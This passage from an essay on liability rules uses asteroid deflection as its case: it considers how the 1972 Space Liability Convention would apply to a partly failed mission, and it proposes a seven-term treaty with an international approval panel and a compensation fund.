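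A regulatory duty is better still when the government knows what it wants done and who should do it. An electric utility owns its power lines, so a regulator can order it to clear the brush beneath them. A regulator can't easily use a duty to get a company to start producing vaccines or a farmer to volunteer to conduct prescribed burns.

The government can also replace the threat of lawsuits with penalties. Contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy pay nothing to accident victims, because the government covers their liability, up to $16.6 billion. But the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can go to prison for knowing and wilful violations. Fines can punish a dangerous mistake even if it hurt nobody, but a regulator has to notice the mistake and be willing to act.

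### Deflecting an asteroid

Asteroid deflection is a good test of these choices because nobody has had to make them yet. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Neither asteroid threatened Earth, but the same method might someday deflect a dangerous one.

A deflection mission might not push an asteroid hard enough to make it miss Earth. When astronomers first discover a threatening asteroid, they usually can't tell where it would land, but they know the possible impact points lie along a narrow strip across the globe. In early 2025 they briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, somewhere between the eastern Pacific and South Asia. A deflection moves the impact point along the strip until it leaves the planet. A mission that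 only partly succeeds could therefore move the impact from one country to another and destroy part of the second.

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, so the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. Compensation has no cap and should restore the victims to the position they would have been in without the damage. States that launch a mission together are each liable for the full amount.

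It isn't clear that this covers a deflected asteroid. The spacecraft is a space object, but the asteroid isn't, since nobody launched it. The launching state could argue that the drafters had falling satellites in mind. The injured state would answer that the spacecraft caused the damage by changing the asteroid's path. There is no precedent to resolve this. The best-known claim, over a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris across Canada in 1978, ended in a settlement of 3 million Canadian dollars.

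Suppose an asteroid will do $500 billion of damage to country A. Country C, which is not in danger, can launch a mission for $2 billion. The mission has a 95 percent chance of making the asteroid miss and a 5 percent chance of dropping it on country B, where it would do $300 billion of damage. The mission is worth $483 billion to the world. But if C is liable for the damage to B, it expects to lose $17 billion.

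This is the landowner's problem on a much larger scale, but there is no evidence on whether liability would stop C. It might not, because governments don't behave like landowners, and few leaders would want to explain that they let millions of people die for fear of a claim. The stronger reason for a special rule is that B gains nothing from the mission and may try to prevent it unless somebody promises to pay for the damage.

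C can create risk as well as reduce it. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for pushing asteroids away could be used to push one towards Earth. Protection should therefore cover a particular mission rather than a country's whole asteroid programme.

### A draft rule

States could agree to the following terms in advance, before anyone knows which of them will be A, B or C.

1. A state that carries out an approved deflection mission owes other members nothing for damage the asteroid does because the mission changed its path.
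2. An international panel of astronomers approves a mission only if the chance of impact is at least 1 percent. The launching state must first publish its plan, including where the asteroid could land if the mission partly fails, and consult the countries in that area if time allows.
3. The state loses its protection if it hides information, departs from the plan without an urgent reason, or is grossly negligent.
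4. A fund pays the victims for deaths, injuries, lost property and evacuation, without proof of fault. Members contribute according to their national income, and those on the asteroid's original path contribute more.
5. The 1972 Convention still applies to everything else, including a rocket that crashes on launch.
6. If a country outside the agreement makes a claim against the launching state, the members share the cost.
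7. The agreement lasts for 15 years. Missions launched in that time stay protected.

The fourth term follows Porat's idea that people who benefit should help to pay, adjusted because the asteroid may be heading for a poor country. The sixth is needed because a treaty can't take away the rights of countries that haven't joined it.

One drawback of the rule is that a launching state would no longer have to pay for ordinary carelessness. Safety would depend instead on the panel's review, the state's reputation and its own share of the fund. This is tolerable mainly because only a few governments could attempt a mission, and other countries would be watching closely. The rule would be a poor model for an activity that thousands of private companies carry out unobserved.

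Country B would also exchange a claim against one rich state for a claim against a fund that might not have $300 billion. The members could promise to make up the difference, but some would probably refuse when asked to pay. The original claim may not be worth much more, since a commission's award under the Convention is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be.

The 1 percent threshold could also delay missions. A small push many years before impact can deflect an asteroid as much as a large push later, but astronomers are least certain about an asteroid's path when it is still far away. Waiting for the estimated probability of impact to reach 1 percent could make the mission harder and a partial failure more likely. A lower threshold would protect earlier missions, but also more missions against asteroids that would have missed Earth anyway.
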